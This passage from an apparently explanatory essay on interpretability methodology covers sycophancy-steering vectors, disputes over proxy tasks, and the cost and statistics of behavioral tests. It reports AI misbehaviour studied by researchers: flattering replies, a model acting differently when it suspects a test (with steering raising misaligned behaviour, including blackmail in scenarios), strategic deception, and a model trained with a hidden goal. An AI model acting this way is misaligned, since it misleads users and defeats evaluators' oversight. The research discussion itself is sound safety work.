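Flattering replies alone fell from 47% to 39%, so a team that ignored unreadable text would report an improvement of 8 points instead of 6. The d′ calculated from the last two rows is about 1.5 in both conditions, so the vector made the model less likely to agree but no better at distinguishing correct statements from false ones.

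The team can report that, at this layer and strength, the vector reduced flattering or unreadable replies by 6 points in English conversations where users share opinions or work. Alongside this result, it should report that the model also agreed less often with correct statements. It should not claim that it has found the model's "sycophancy direction" or that the vector makes the model honest. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues has a line for where a result applies "(and not beyond)" and another for alternative explanations the study has not ruled out. One such explanation here is that the vector makes the model colder in general.

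The study supports a claim about one vector in one model. Validating the A/B logit difference as a surrogate would take many such pairs of effects and continued random audits in free text.

### The dispute over proxy tasks

Researchers disagree about how closely to tie their work to measurable outcomes. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a close tie in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Their team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, which use today's models to give measurable feedback on progress toward a larger safety goal.

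Their argument comes partly from their own work on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features that people can try to interpret. During much of 2024, the team measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reconstruct the activations, which was an unvalidated surrogate for usefulness. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for the method to be useful. Tests on tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on these features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

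A proxy task is still a surrogate when the real goal concerns future models. Google DeepMind warns that researchers who optimize too hard for a proxy will fit its quirks, an instance of Goodhart's law. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score very well on a benchmark while missing strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, and to change the proxy when it does.

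Joshi and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the task but fail at the real goal. They want researchers to state the assumptions under which a result should carry over, so that it is clear what to check before deployment. But those assumptions also need testing, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their framework predicts failures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the fidelity of proxies as an open problem.

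Another worry is that measurable tasks will crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for whether a metric improves. Work on internals takes extra effort but must compete with simpler methods on the second scoreboard, so research that teaches a lot without improving a metric may end. This account of incentives is plausible, but the essay gives no data on which projects have stopped. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the aim of fully understanding networks, partly because such understanding can help researchers choose between hypotheses that are otherwise hard to distinguish. One commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

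Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they want part of the field to pursue it. They disagree among themselves about how large that part should be, but think too many researchers already prefer such work. They suggest exploring freely for about two weeks and then looking for a way to test the result. The test can be a simple prediction about what an intervention will do, and it can measure understanding directly. In one study they cite, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

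Much of the disagreement is about which projects to fund or start, and researchers on either side can follow the protocol above. Basic research on components doesn't need a behavioral outcome as long as its claims are about components. A researcher who claims that a finding helps control behavior must test that behavior, whatever the original motive was.

Work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against its suspicion of being tested shows how to limit the damage from optimizing a proxy. According to Google DeepMind, steering raised the rate of misaligned behavior from 0% to about 8%. Google DeepMind's post recommends tuning such a vector on how well it suppresses the suspicion, and never on how much misaligned behavior it produces. A search for the vector that produces the most misbehavior might find one that causes it directly, rather than by removing the suspicion. Suppression was not a sufficient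 measure either, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone in the scenarios, and researchers had to investigate further. Researchers who choose among vectors after seeing such results need new scenarios for the final test.

### The cost and noise of behavioral tests

A more practical objection is that behavioral tests are expensive. Joshi and colleagues note that interventions require many experiments and that people often have to label the outputs. The protocol above needs 21,000 replies for its final test, or about 4 million tokens at 200 tokens each, which is modest for an open model. Having an LLM judge those replies would cost about $65, assuming 1,000 tokens of input per reply and the same average price per token as in Joshi and colleagues' study of claims. They paid about $139 for 1,468 classifications by eight models, with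 roughly 30,000 tokens of input each. Human labels cost more, since 2,000 labels take 33 hours at one minute per reply.

Free text is also noisier than a logit, but researchers can reduce the noise by using the same prompts in both conditions. Suppose that among the n = 1,000 prompts, b = 150 go from a bad reply to a good one with the vector, and c = 90 go the other way. The change is 6 percentage points, and its standard error is

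√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(240 − 3.6) / 1,000 ≈ 1.5 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 3 to 9 points. If each condition used different prompts, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the team would need about twice as many replies for the same precision.

Screening with a readout makes sense because testing all 32 settings on 1,000 prompts each would take 32,000 replies before the final test began. The number of replies needed is a weak reason to skip the final test for a behavior as common as flattery, but a much stronger one for rare deception. Researchers studying rare deception may have to rely on a surrogate, and should then limit their claim to that surrogate until they have evidence that it predicts the behavior.
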